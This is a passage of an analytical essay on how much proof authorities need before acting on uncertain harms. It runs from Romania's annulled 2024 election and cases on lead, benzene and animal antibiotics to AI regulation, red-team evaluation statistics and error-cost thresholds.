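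Better evidence was available in principle. TikTok knows which accounts in Romania watched videos from the paid and coordinated accounts, and how often. If fewer than 234,000 voters had seen them, the campaign could not have given Georgescu a place that another candidate would otherwise have won. A larger audience would not have proved an effect, but a survey comparing those viewers with similar people who had not seen the videos would have given the judges firmer evidence than a comparison of two polls.

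### What investigators found afterwards

The presidency maintains that later checks have confirmed the indications the court relied on, but the public record is more mixed. In December 2024 the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the tax agency had traced the money behind one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate in the race and belonged to the governing coalition. The party acknowledged hiring the firm that ran the campaign but denied paying to promote Georgescu.

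If that account is right, part of the promotion was still unlabelled political advertising, and voters did not know who had paid for it. But it would also mean that neither Georgescu nor a foreign state had paid, which hardly supports the finding that he concealed his spending and makes his sudden popularity weaker evidence of a foreign plot. The presidency now says that the ruling did not rest on foreign interference, although suspicion of it had dominated the public debate.

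Prosecutors made more progress on the payments by "bogpr". In March 2025 they detained the programmer Bogdan Peșchir, whom they believed to be behind the account, on suspicion of bribing voters. In February they had opened a criminal case against Georgescu on several counts, including false statements about his campaign financing. That September they sent Georgescu to trial with the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and others over an alleged plan to stir up violence in Bucharest in the days after the annulment. Because the alleged plan concerned events after the court's decision, even a conviction would not show that the court had been right to annul the election. On 23 November 2026 Georgescu left custody for house arrest, and Simion called him a political prisoner.

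On 5 December 2024, the day before Decision 32, the European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data relating to risks its systems might pose to elections. On 17 December it opened formal proceedings to examine whether TikTok had done enough about paid political content and coordinated manipulation of its recommendations. The proceedings fall under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which obliges platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections.

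To establish an infringement, the Commission must show that the precautions were inadequate, but not that any Romanian voted differently as a result. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, which is a severe penalty but does not annul any votes. The order to preserve data required even less proof, and it protected the evidence that the Romanian judges lacked.

### The cases in Strasbourg

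Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected his application as inadmissible in early 2025. The Convention's guarantee of free elections applies to the legislature, and the court held that Romania's president is not part of it. It also rejected his other complaints, without examining whether the intelligence notes justified annulling the election. A parliamentary candidate in the same position would have had a much better chance of a ruling on that question.

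A few months later the same court heard the opposite complaint in *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom*. Three former British members of parliament argued that their government had failed to investigate Russian interference in elections and to protect voters against it. The judges accepted that there was credible evidence of interference serious enough to impair the very essence of the right to free elections. But they found no violation, because they held that states have wide discretion in this field and that Britain, despite a slow start, had responded with parliamentary inquiries, new legislation and specialised government units.

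Grabenwarter, one of the Venice Commission's rapporteurs, explains that the judges relied on the Commission's work to conclude that disinformation can threaten democracy and that states have a duty to respond. The Commission had also acknowledged that the effect of influence campaigns is much harder to establish objectively than a counting error, and the judges treated this uncertainty as a reason to leave the choice of response to the state.

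That discretion would only partly support Decision 32, though the decision's defenders could claim it for Romania too. It makes sense to give a government latitude over measures like Britain's inquiry, statute and new offices when the evidence is unclear. But annulment takes away the votes of people accused of nothing, which is why the Venice Commission wants judges to have only narrow discretion over it.

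### Defenders and critics two years later

Defenders argue that the judges had to choose between two bad options two days before the run-off. If they had let the vote go ahead, a candidate who might owe his place to illegal money could have become president, with authority over the armed forces, while investigators spent years tracing the payments. The Venice Commission says that annulment should do less harm than accepting a flawed result, and that a court may take account of state sovereignty when a foreign attack leaves the consequences uncertain. Marian Enache, the court's president at the time, calls the decision a form of "preventive constitutional justice" (Pușcaș, 2026, *Marian Enache explică mecanismul anulării alegerilor din 2024 și propune noi reguli*).

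In remarks reported by Cristescu (2026) in *Nicușor Dan*, Dan argues more broadly that an election's legitimacy no longer depends only on counting the votes correctly, because thousands of paid fake accounts, or an algorithm, can drown out real citizens. This is a serious objection to any test based only on ballots. A recount like the one in late November could never have detected such a harm, however large. A rule requiring proof of its effect on votes would leave a well-funded anonymous campaign practically free to act.

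Critics answer that the court had no legal power to annul the election. AUR's report of more than 430 pages came out of a six-month inquiry by a Chamber of Deputies committee chaired by Laura Gherasim, a member of the party. In AUR's *Comunicat de presă* (2026), she accuses the presidency of confusing the court's reasons for annulling the election with its legal authority to do so. She adds that the court had no proof of fraud capable of changing the order of candidates for the run-off. She has a point on Article 52, because its conditions have little purpose if a general duty to watch over the procedure allows the judges to annul an election without meeting them.

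Georgescu called the ruling an official coup d'état, and Lasconi, who had the most to lose among his opponents, also objected. She called it illegal and told the authorities they were leading the country into anarchy (Cristescu (2026), in *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor*, collects both reactions). Ciolacu, who had just missed the run-off by 2,740 votes, praised the ruling as the only correct solution. The annulment erased his defeat. Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Constitutional Court, describes the decision as a black stain on the court's history in an interview with Novacovici (2026), in *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR*.

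AUR is hardly a neutral investigator either. In the first round of the rerun, Simion gained more than anyone from Georgescu's exclusion, and his party now wants the votes of Georgescu's supporters. According to Háromszék's *Az AUR jelentése az elnökválasztás érvénytelenítéséről* (2026), Gherasim blames Iohannis, the Constitutional Court and the European Commission, and considers the annulment an unlawful seizure of power. The witnesses included Șoșoacă, whom the court had removed from the ballot, and Cristian Terheș, one of the two candidates who had asked the court to annul the first round in November 2024. Simion admits that the report does not answer every question.

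The state could provide some of the missing answers. AUR is demanding that the government declassify the papers from the defence council's 2024 meeting, and Dan has not yet published the report he promised on the annulment. Enache wants parliament to amend the electoral law. The Venice Commission had already recommended clearer rules on when a court may annul an election and whether it may do so on its own initiative. A rule allowing the judges to postpone a run-off for a few weeks would also have helped, because they could have heard Georgescu and obtained TikTok's records before deciding whether to discard 9.4 million ballots.

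## Acting on plausible risk before harm is proved

Defenders of a precautionary threshold point out that proof of a slow, widespread harm consists largely of injuries that have already happened, so an authority that must wait for proof uses the public as a test group. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments adopted a weaker version of the precautionary approach, declaring that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A stronger version also shifts the burden of proof to sellers, who must show that their products are safe. American judges have accepted the weaker version and resisted the stronger one, which helps to explain two decisions that seem to contradict each other.

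### Lead in petrol

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in steps to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to regulate any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Ethyl Corporation and other companies sued, arguing that these words required proof of actual harm. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit set the rules aside, but the full court restored them by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

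Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in high doses, that the body absorbs it from the air, or that cars emitted about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food and old paint, and researchers couldn't tell which source the lead in someone's blood had come from. Everyone breathed the same air, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. Emissions had been at their current level for only 15 to 20 years, too short to show the effects of lifetime exposure, and a decisive experiment would have required poisoning people.

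Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that a hurricane endangers a town even if it misses. He also rejected Ethyl's fallback argument that the harm must at least be probable. In his view danger combines probability and severity, so a small chance of a grave harm can justify a rule as well as a large chance of a lesser one. The agency could rely on trends, imperfect projections and preliminary data without "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect", but it could not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

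Ethyl also argued that exhaust had to be dangerous "in and of itself". Wright replied that 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from the air alone would pose no danger, but another 30 from food would bring the total to a level that definitely threatened health. If each source had to be dangerous by itself, no agency could regulate any of them. A regulator could use the same reasoning for several chatbots or campaigns that each add a little to one harm.

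Another section of the same Act required proof of an actual adverse effect before the EPA could list a pollutant. Listing triggered a series of compulsory state plans that took priority over cost, and Wright thought a stricter threshold reasonable for such a disruptive step.

Later evidence showed that the EPA was right. The average blood lead level in young American children fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to under 4 around 1990, partly because manufacturers also removed lead from food cans and paint. American health officials now flag a child for follow-up at 3.5, roughly a ninth of the level that Wright treated as harmless. However, one success doesn't show how often an agency that reasons this way will be wrong.

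### Benzene in the workplace

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene was known to cause leukaemia at high doses. The only evidence of a leukaemia risk at or below the old limit was a Dow Chemical study, which found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers when 0.2 would have been expected. Chance alone would produce such a result less than once in 800 times. But all three workers had probably handled other suspected carcinogens, and the study found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much higher exposure. OSHA relied instead on a general policy of assuming that no dose of a carcinogen is safe unless industry proves otherwise, and setting the lowest limit industry could manage.

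In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's stricter benzene limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote that OSHA first had to find a "significant risk" at the existing limit. He reasoned that workplaces contained thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, and that OSHA's policy would have let it impose enormous costs for little or no benefit. He put the burden on the agency to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not". Only two other justices joined the part of his opinion on the burden of proof.

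This standard is less strict than it sounds, because OSHA had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed, not that any particular person would more likely than not fall ill. Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death might well be significant, but that one in a billion could not be. He let OSHA make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported, and did not require it to wait for deaths. In *Ethyl*, too, the EPA had found a significant risk. The decisions differ mainly because OSHA had ruled against industry whenever evidence was missing, and Stevens would not allow that unless Congress had authorized it.

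An industry witness may already have given OSHA the figure it needed, estimating that current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is at most 15 deaths over a 45-year working life, or 1 in 2,000, which is half the risk in Stevens's example. OSHA dismissed the estimate as too low when it could have argued that even this risk was significant. In the invented chatbot example, 100 extra cases a year among ten million users amount to a similar risk, about 1 in 2,200 for someone who uses the chatbot for 45 years. So a relative risk of 1.1 can be large enough to regulate, if the regulator can establish it, even though it is very weak evidence about any one patient.

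OSHA eventually made its own estimate that a career spent at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and in 1987 it restored the limit of 1 part per million. The United Steelworkers union had meanwhile gone back to court, where the D.C. Circuit (*In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC*) treated it as undisputed that benzene poses significant health risks. The Supreme Court's demand for a number was reasonable, but William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan, two specialists in occupational health, later estimated that the delay of nearly ten years would cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths.

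Stevens also noted that OSHA could handle the uncertainty more cheaply by requiring air monitoring and medical tests even where exposure was below the legal limit. It could then check its assumptions against the results and lower the limit if the assumptions proved wrong. An agency needs little proof of harm to justify such a requirement, and the results provide more evidence.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

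In 1998 the Council of the European Union banned the use of four antibiotics, including virginiamycin, to make farm animals grow faster. It feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, so that related human medicines would stop working. Denmark had already banned virginiamycin, although its hospitals did not yet use those medicines. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban.

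Pfizer asked the Court of First Instance to suspend the ban while it sued. The court's president refused in 1999 because economic interests could not outweigh the protection of public health, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999). In September 2002 the court upheld the ban.

According to Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, the judges held that a preventive measure cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk" or on scientifically unverified conjecture. Independent experts must first assess the best data available. But the authority does not have to prove that the risk is real or how serious it would be, or wait for people to fall ill. Politicians then decide how much risk society should accept. They may reject their scientific committee's advice if they give reasons of at least the same scientific quality. The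 Council met these conditions because it could cite several studies of how resistance spreads, and because resistance is almost impossible to reverse once it has spread.

*Pfizer* thus sets a minimum for the quality of the evidence but does not specify how probable the harm must be. This leaves governments a lot of political discretion, because judges who look only for a manifest error will seldom stop a government that has a few respectable studies supporting it. The test still excludes some decisions. Romania's Constitutional Court relied on intelligence summaries that no independent expert had assessed when it annulled an election, so its decision would have failed the test regardless of how many votes were affected.

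### What the rules that reach AI require

Laws that cover AI contain several versions of this threshold. The wording matters because each version requires a different degree of probability and applies it to a different link between the system and the harm.

| Rule | Required link to harm | What it triggers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5, on manipulation | "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm | Ban | In force since February 2025 |
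| EU AI Act, Article 5, on sexual images | "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" | Ban | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Causal link, or "reasonable likelihood" of one | Incident report | Covers high-risk systems, whose rules start in December 2027 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | "actual or foreseeable" negative effects | Risk assessment, then mitigation | In force for the largest platforms |
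| US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury | Order to stop | In force |
| California's SB 53 | "foreseeable and material risk" of catastrophe | Published safety plan | In force since January 2026 |

Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. An authority can act when harm is only reasonably likely, but it must show that the system caused people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Nobody can observe this in a campaign aimed at voters, and it is unclear whether a changed vote is a "significant harm" to anyone. The neighbouring ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social situation does not mention a changed decision, and the Act's preamble says that the harm may accumulate over time. That ban would better fit a chatbot that exploited vulnerable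 users.

Regulators do not need to find a victim to apply the European Union's ban on AI systems that generate certain sexual material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, forbids companies to sell a system that generates realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies if this is the system's purpose, or if it is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent. An inspector can test for such an outcome by entering prompts and recording the output. The same test cannot establish illness or persuasion, which depend on how people respond.

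Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the July amendments postponed the rules that define those systems. These rules apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as recruitment tools and systems meant to influence voters, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

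Even when it takes effect, Article 73 will be poorly suited to diffuse harm, because a provider examines one incident at a time. In the invented example, the chatbot causes 100 of the 1,100 cases, so the chance that it caused any given one is about 9%. A provider could justifiably decide that 9% is not a "reasonable likelihood" and report none of them.

Other EU duties already apply. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health or on society as a whole, so it covers harm that is visible only in aggregate. Most transparency duties were not delayed either. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator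 AKOS, notes that companies must still comply with those on chatbots and deepfakes. Developers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark synthetic content.

The Digital Services Act, the law behind the European Commission's TikTok proceedings, has the lowest threshold in the table. It requires an assessment of any foreseeable negative effect on elections or public health, even if that effect is improbable. Such a low threshold works because the first step is only an assessment. An election court could not use the same wording, since some negative effect on an election is nearly always foreseeable.

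In the United States, a practice is unfair under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. The Federal Trade Commission has held since 1980 that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, which makes it easier to apply the test to diffuse harm. But the word "likely" has been an obstacle. In a case against LabMD, a medical laboratory whose patient data had leaked, the commission argued that a low probability could be enough if the potential injury was large, much as Wright had reasoned about lead. In 2016 a federal appeals court put the commission's order on hold, saying it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. It later threw out the order on other grounds.

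California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It therefore doesn't cover diffuse harm. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the law became much closer to California's, requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Neither state requires a developer to show that a model is safe.

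### A company that could not rule out the danger

Anthropic applied the stronger version of precaution to itself in May 2025. Its policy at the time required extra protections for any model that could substantially help someone with a basic scientific education make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4, it said it had not determined whether the model had crossed that threshold. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, so it added the protections.

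The decision rested on several tests, none of them conclusive. In one small trial, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. A better plan is still some way from a weapon, and such small trials are imprecise. But the result made it hard to claim that the model gave no meaningful help. The company responded by adding filters to block a narrow class of dangerous answers and tightening security to prevent theft of the model.

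Here the developer bore the burden of proof, and doubt was a reason not to release the model without protections. OSHA had tried to impose the same rule on the benzene industry. The rule was easier to accept in Anthropic's case because the company chose it, the possible harm was catastrophic and the filters affected few ordinary users. But the company wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results, and it could change the policy. Anthropic's example shows that a developer can work under such a rule, though a regulator would need some way to check the developer's tests.

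### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

"Evidence-based policy" can mean that governments should use the best evidence they have or that they should not regulate until the evidence is strong. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue against the second meaning in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They note that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation. They also argue that the evidence on AI is skewed, because developers decide what to disclose, researchers favor harms that are easy to measure, and harms without precedent leave no record. A high standard of proof therefore excludes some kinds of harm more than others, and diffuse harm is among the hardest to measure.

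The history is a fair warning, but it includes only cases in which the alarm was justified. Saccharin was a false alarm. In 1977 American regulators proposed to ban the sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress instead required a warning label and more research. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats did not apply to people, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000. Because the precaution was only a label, the mistake did little harm.

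*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) is more favourable to evidence-based policy, and argues that policy should both follow the evidence and help to produce it. Governments could encourage testing before release, require developers to disclose their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who examine models. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell give a similar list, with 15 goals for policies that would help governments find and study risks. The two papers disagree more about how wary to be of appeals to evidence than about what to do first.

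They do not settle what a government should do if a serious risk remains uncertain after such measures, or while it waits for their results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly and evidence about its effects arrives slowly, so early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while late ones may leave people unprotected. Reporting duties make the dilemma less severe because they impose little burden if the risk proves imaginary, but users can still fall ill during the years it takes to collect the reports. In 2024 a group that included several of Bommasani's co-authors proposed agreeing in advance on which findings would trigger which responses. This would at least prevent a company from demanding better evidence each time the existing evidence went against it.

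### Risks on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle, taken seriously, forbids everything. If any plausible risk is a reason to stop, a government may neither regulate nor do nothing, because both create risks. A ban on a pesticide may protect wildlife but let malaria spread, and strict tests keep dangerous drugs off the market but delay useful ones. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They fear losing what they have more than missing a gain, and they worry about dangers that come easily to mind.

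When lead was removed from petrol, for example, refiners needed another additive, and many chose MTBE, which also reduced smog. Underground fuel tanks leaked, however, and by 2000 the MTBE from tens of thousands of them had polluted groundwater across the United States (McGarity, *MTBE*, 2019). The Clean Air Act had required the EPA, before prohibiting an additive, to find that its likely replacement would not produce equally dangerous emissions. But that check covered exhaust emissions, not leaks from tanks.

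McGarity identifies five points at which the EPA or Congress could have prevented or greatly reduced the crisis. He treats their inaction as a failure of regulation and does not conclude that there had been too much precaution. On this reading, the remedy is to examine the substitute as sceptically as the original. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel argues more generally that a precaution must pass its own test. If a plausible risk of a certain gravity is enough to restrict a product, an equally plausible and grave risk from the restriction is enough to block the restriction. This removes the paralysis in many cases, because the risks on the two sides are seldom equally plausible and grave.

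Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes. When the worst outcome would be disastrous and nobody can assign it a probability, he thinks it can make sense to choose the option whose worst case is least bad, provided that doing so does not sacrifice too much. This principle supports Anthropic's decision on weapons better than it supports restrictions on a chatbot that may harm one user in 100,000 each year.

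His original objection is still strong for the chatbot. The invented example assumes a net increase of 100 cases, but a real chatbot could reduce illness overall. If it made 200 people ill and kept 300 well, withdrawing it would increase illness. A regulator that looked only for a plausible, scientifically supported risk to some users would withdraw it anyway. A duty to monitor outcomes, or a trial in which some users go without the chatbot, could reveal the net effect without depriving everyone of the benefit.

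## Matching the proof to the cost of being wrong

A precautionary threshold lets an authority act on a plausible risk but does not specify how probable the harm must be. An error-cost threshold sets a minimum probability, which rises with the cost of a false alarm and falls with the cost of a missed harm.

### From two costs to a probability

Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse things turn out if the authority acts and there was no harm to prevent. Let *M* be the cost of a missed harm, meaning how much worse things turn out if it does nothing and the harm was real. Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

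*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose requiring labels on AI-made campaign videos does 1 unit of harm if the videos are harmless, and not requiring them does 19 units if the videos are harmful. The threshold for requiring labels is then 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. If annulling a sound election is nine times as bad as letting a manipulated one stand, the threshold for annulment is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is how the preponderance standard is usually read.

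The standard of proof should depend only on how harmful it is to intervene wrongly relative to wrongly failing to intervene. The legal scholar Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that high stakes alone do not justify a stricter standard, because they often make both mistakes worse. He compares the choice to medicine, where a doctor may recommend a cheap, safe vitamin to patients who have only a small chance of benefiting, but will want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before starting a dangerous cancer treatment.

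*M* includes only harm that the intervention would have prevented. In the labelling example, *M* is 19 if labels cost 1 unit and prevent harm worth 20. If they prevented only a tenth of that harm, worth 2, *M* would be 1 and the threshold would rise to 50%. So an authority needs evidence of the harm and evidence that its remedy works.

Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, starts from the same two costs but argues that courts compare the parties' stories instead of measuring one against a fixed probability. Under this approach, the claimant wins an ordinary lawsuit if her story is more probable than the defendant's. With two possible stories, this is the same as the 50% rule, but with more than two it can give a different answer. Suppose a chatbot's users are diagnosed with an illness unusually often. There is a 40% chance that the chatbot is responsible, a 35% chance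 that people who were already unwell started using it, and a 25% chance that its users see doctors more often. The first story is more probable than either of the others, so the users would win, although the chatbot is probably not responsible.

Cheng offers this mainly as a description of trials, and concedes that it is "almost certainly suboptimal" if the purpose of trials is to maximise social welfare. A regulator deciding whether to withdraw the chatbot should add the probabilities of the two innocent explanations, since withdrawal would be a mistake under either.

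### Why a good detector can still fall short

Suppose a detector flags 95% of manipulated election campaigns and, by mistake, 5% of clean ones, and that 2% of all campaigns are manipulated. Of 1,000 campaigns, 20 are manipulated and 980 are clean. The detector flags 19 of the 20 and 49 of the 980, so only 19 of the 68 flagged campaigns are manipulated. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

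(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.019 / 0.068 ≈ 28%

A 28% chance of manipulation easily justifies an inspection, which may settle the matter, but it is far below the 90% needed for an annulment. A court that annulled every flagged result would void 49 clean results along with 19 manipulated ones.

A second detector would help most if its errors were unrelated to the first one's. Before any flag, the odds of manipulation are 1 to 49. A flag is 19 times as likely for a manipulated campaign as for a clean one, so it raises the odds to 19 to 49. A second, independent flag would raise them to 361 to 49, a probability of 88%, just short of 90%. Two detectors trained on the same past cases would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second flag would add much less.

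Courts tend to ignore the starting odds. Cheng argues that fairness leads them to start the parties at even odds, from which a single flag would raise the probability to 95%, enough to annul. He illustrates the error with a puzzle from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue, a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. Out of every 100 cabs, the witness would correctly identify 12 as blue and mistake 17 green ones for blue, so the chance that the cab was blue is 41%.

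Capping the false alarm rate does not solve this problem. Cheng suggests that the criminal standard works like a cap on the share of innocent defendants whom courts convict, for example 5%. The detector meets that cap, yet 72% of its flags are wrong because clean campaigns far outnumber the rest.

*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for companies that audit their AI systems for bias. An audit may show that a system correctly identifies suitable people four percentage points less often in one group than in another. The company cannot tell from that figure alone whether to change the system, collect more data or keep monitoring. In the paper's simulations, acting on the measured gap alone led to both false alarms and missed interventions.

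The same arithmetic applies when a developer has to show that a model is safe. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who should therefore allow release only if the probability of danger is below about 1%. Suppose the regulator starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, and an unsafe model gives harmful answers twice as often as an acceptable one. If an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, the developer needs 915 test prompts without a harmful answer. If it does so for one in 10,000, the developer needs 92,097. Both numbers exceed the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used test set.

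At an unsafe rate of one in 1,000, a perfect score on AdvBench would lower the probability of danger only from 50% to about 44%. A regulator who accepted only such tests as evidence would in effect forbid the release of any model suspected of a rare danger. Kaur proposes gathering better evidence, for example by having skilled testers try to draw out the harmful behaviour. If they succeeded against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt would lower the probability of danger from 50% to 10%.

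### A ladder of interventions

Each kind of intervention has its own threshold because a false alarm does more harm with some than with others. The invented ratios below show how an authority could arrange the steps against a suspect campaign or product.

| Step | What a false alarm costs | Whether the authority can undo it | *F* : *M* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require a report | Staff time | Little to undo | 1 : 99 | 1% |
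| Inspect | Disruption and some loss of privacy | Mostly | 1 : 24 | 4% |
| Require a label | Less trust in honest material | Yes, though people may remember the label | 1 : 19 | 5% |
| Limit reach | Fewer people see lawful speech | Yes, but not after the vote | 2 : 3 | 40% |
| Suspend | Users lose the service for a time | Yes, if the service can resume | 3 : 2 | 60% |
| Recall or annul | Users lose the product, or voters lose their votes | No | 9 : 1 | 90% |

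An authority should compare each step with the best milder one as well as with doing nothing. Suppose a harm, if real, would cause a loss of 20 units. A label imposes a loss of 1 unit and prevents half the harm, while a suspension imposes a loss of 7 units and prevents all of it. Compared with doing nothing, the suspension is worthwhile if the probability that the harm is real exceeds 35%. Compared with the label, it imposes 6 more units of loss and prevents 10 more units of harm, so it is worthwhile only above 60%.

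Reversibility matters because better evidence may arrive later. Suppose a chatbot will be in use for another 24 weeks, and an investigation will establish within four weeks whether it is harmful. Removing it wastes 3 units a week if it is harmless and saves 2 units a week if it is harmful. Recalling it permanently now wastes 72 units if it is harmless, while waiting for the investigation allows 8 units of harm if it is harmful. The probability of harm needed to justify an immediate permanent recall is therefore 72/(72 + 8), or 90%. A four-week suspension would waste only 12 units if the chatbot is harmless, so its threshold is 12/(12 + 8), or 60%.

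In this example, the regulator should never recall the chatbot before the investigation ends, because a suspension prevents the same harm during those weeks and wastes less if the alarm is false. A court has no middle option if the law does not let it postpone a vote, as in Romania in 2024.

Waiting is less attractive when the harm is permanent. If the chatbot did 18 units of harm a week, net of its benefits, the threshold would fall to 50% for an immediate recall and 14% for a suspension. Waiting is also pointless if no better evidence will arrive. A risk-limiting audit, which checks a random sample of paper ballots, can resolve doubts about a vote count within days, but waiting will not reveal which voters a campaign persuaded.

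Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, treat irreversibility as a separate criterion. They ask whether anyone can contain the harm, regain control of the system, repair it technically and return society to its earlier state. The answers can differ, since a platform may be able to delete a fabricated video in minutes while many viewers go on believing it.

Designers of AI systems have begun to use similar ladders. *CENTRY* (2026) gives a numerical example of a monitor for an AI system that consults outside documents before answering. As the probability of a problem with those documents rises, the monitor first does nothing, then disables a doubtful source, and then requires two approved sources to agree before the system can answer confidently. The paper argues that such a step is reasonable before anyone knows whether the original answer was wrong,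 partly because it is reversible. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) adds the option of narrowing a system's use. For example, evidence that a chatbot can draft messages for a clinician to check does not show that it can safely advise patients alone.

### How the threshold changes behaviour

Kaplow mainly argues that a threshold affects what people do before any case arises. He separates decisions about future conduct, such as licensing a drug, from penalties for past conduct. For the first kind, he ends up weighing costs as the formula does. For instance, a driving examiner should want more assurance about someone who will carry hazardous cargo than about an ordinary driver.

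A penalty for past conduct mainly serves to influence other people. A lower threshold deters more people from harmful acts but also scares more people away from harmless ones, which Kaplow calls chilling. Suppose an election agency makes it easier to fine the organisers of covert AI campaigns. This stops 30 manipulated campaigns that would each have done 50 units of net harm, and deters 400 honest groups from running campaigns worth 2 units each. The gain is 1,500 and the loss is 800, so the change is worthwhile. This calculation does not include the probability that any particular defendant is guilty. Kaplow admits the real quantities would be hard to find.

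A stricter standard of proof can even lead to more wrongful penalties. If it deters fewer harmful acts, investigators open more cases, and more innocent people come under suspicion.

Annulment does both jobs, since it decides who will govern and discourages future manipulation. A low threshold for annulment would also make the evidence less reliable. If one flag were enough to void a result, opponents of the likely winner would have a reason to buy her fake followers. If this raised the share of clean campaigns that the detector flags from 5% to 20%, the chance that a flagged campaign was manipulated would fall from 28% to about 9%.

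### Thresholds fixed in advance

Several recent proposals would set the trigger before the evidence arrives. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model can do this, then these protections must be in place". In its main example, the trigger is a model that could guide a malicious person through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would then have to store the model securely and offer it only in ways that reliably prevent users from getting such advice. The trigger can include a safety buffer, so that these duties start when tests suggest the model is close to having that ability.

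Such a commitment can appeal to people who disagree about how likely the danger is. Those who think it is near expect protections soon, while those who think it is remote expect to pay for little more than testing. But they still need to agree on how bad each mistake would be.

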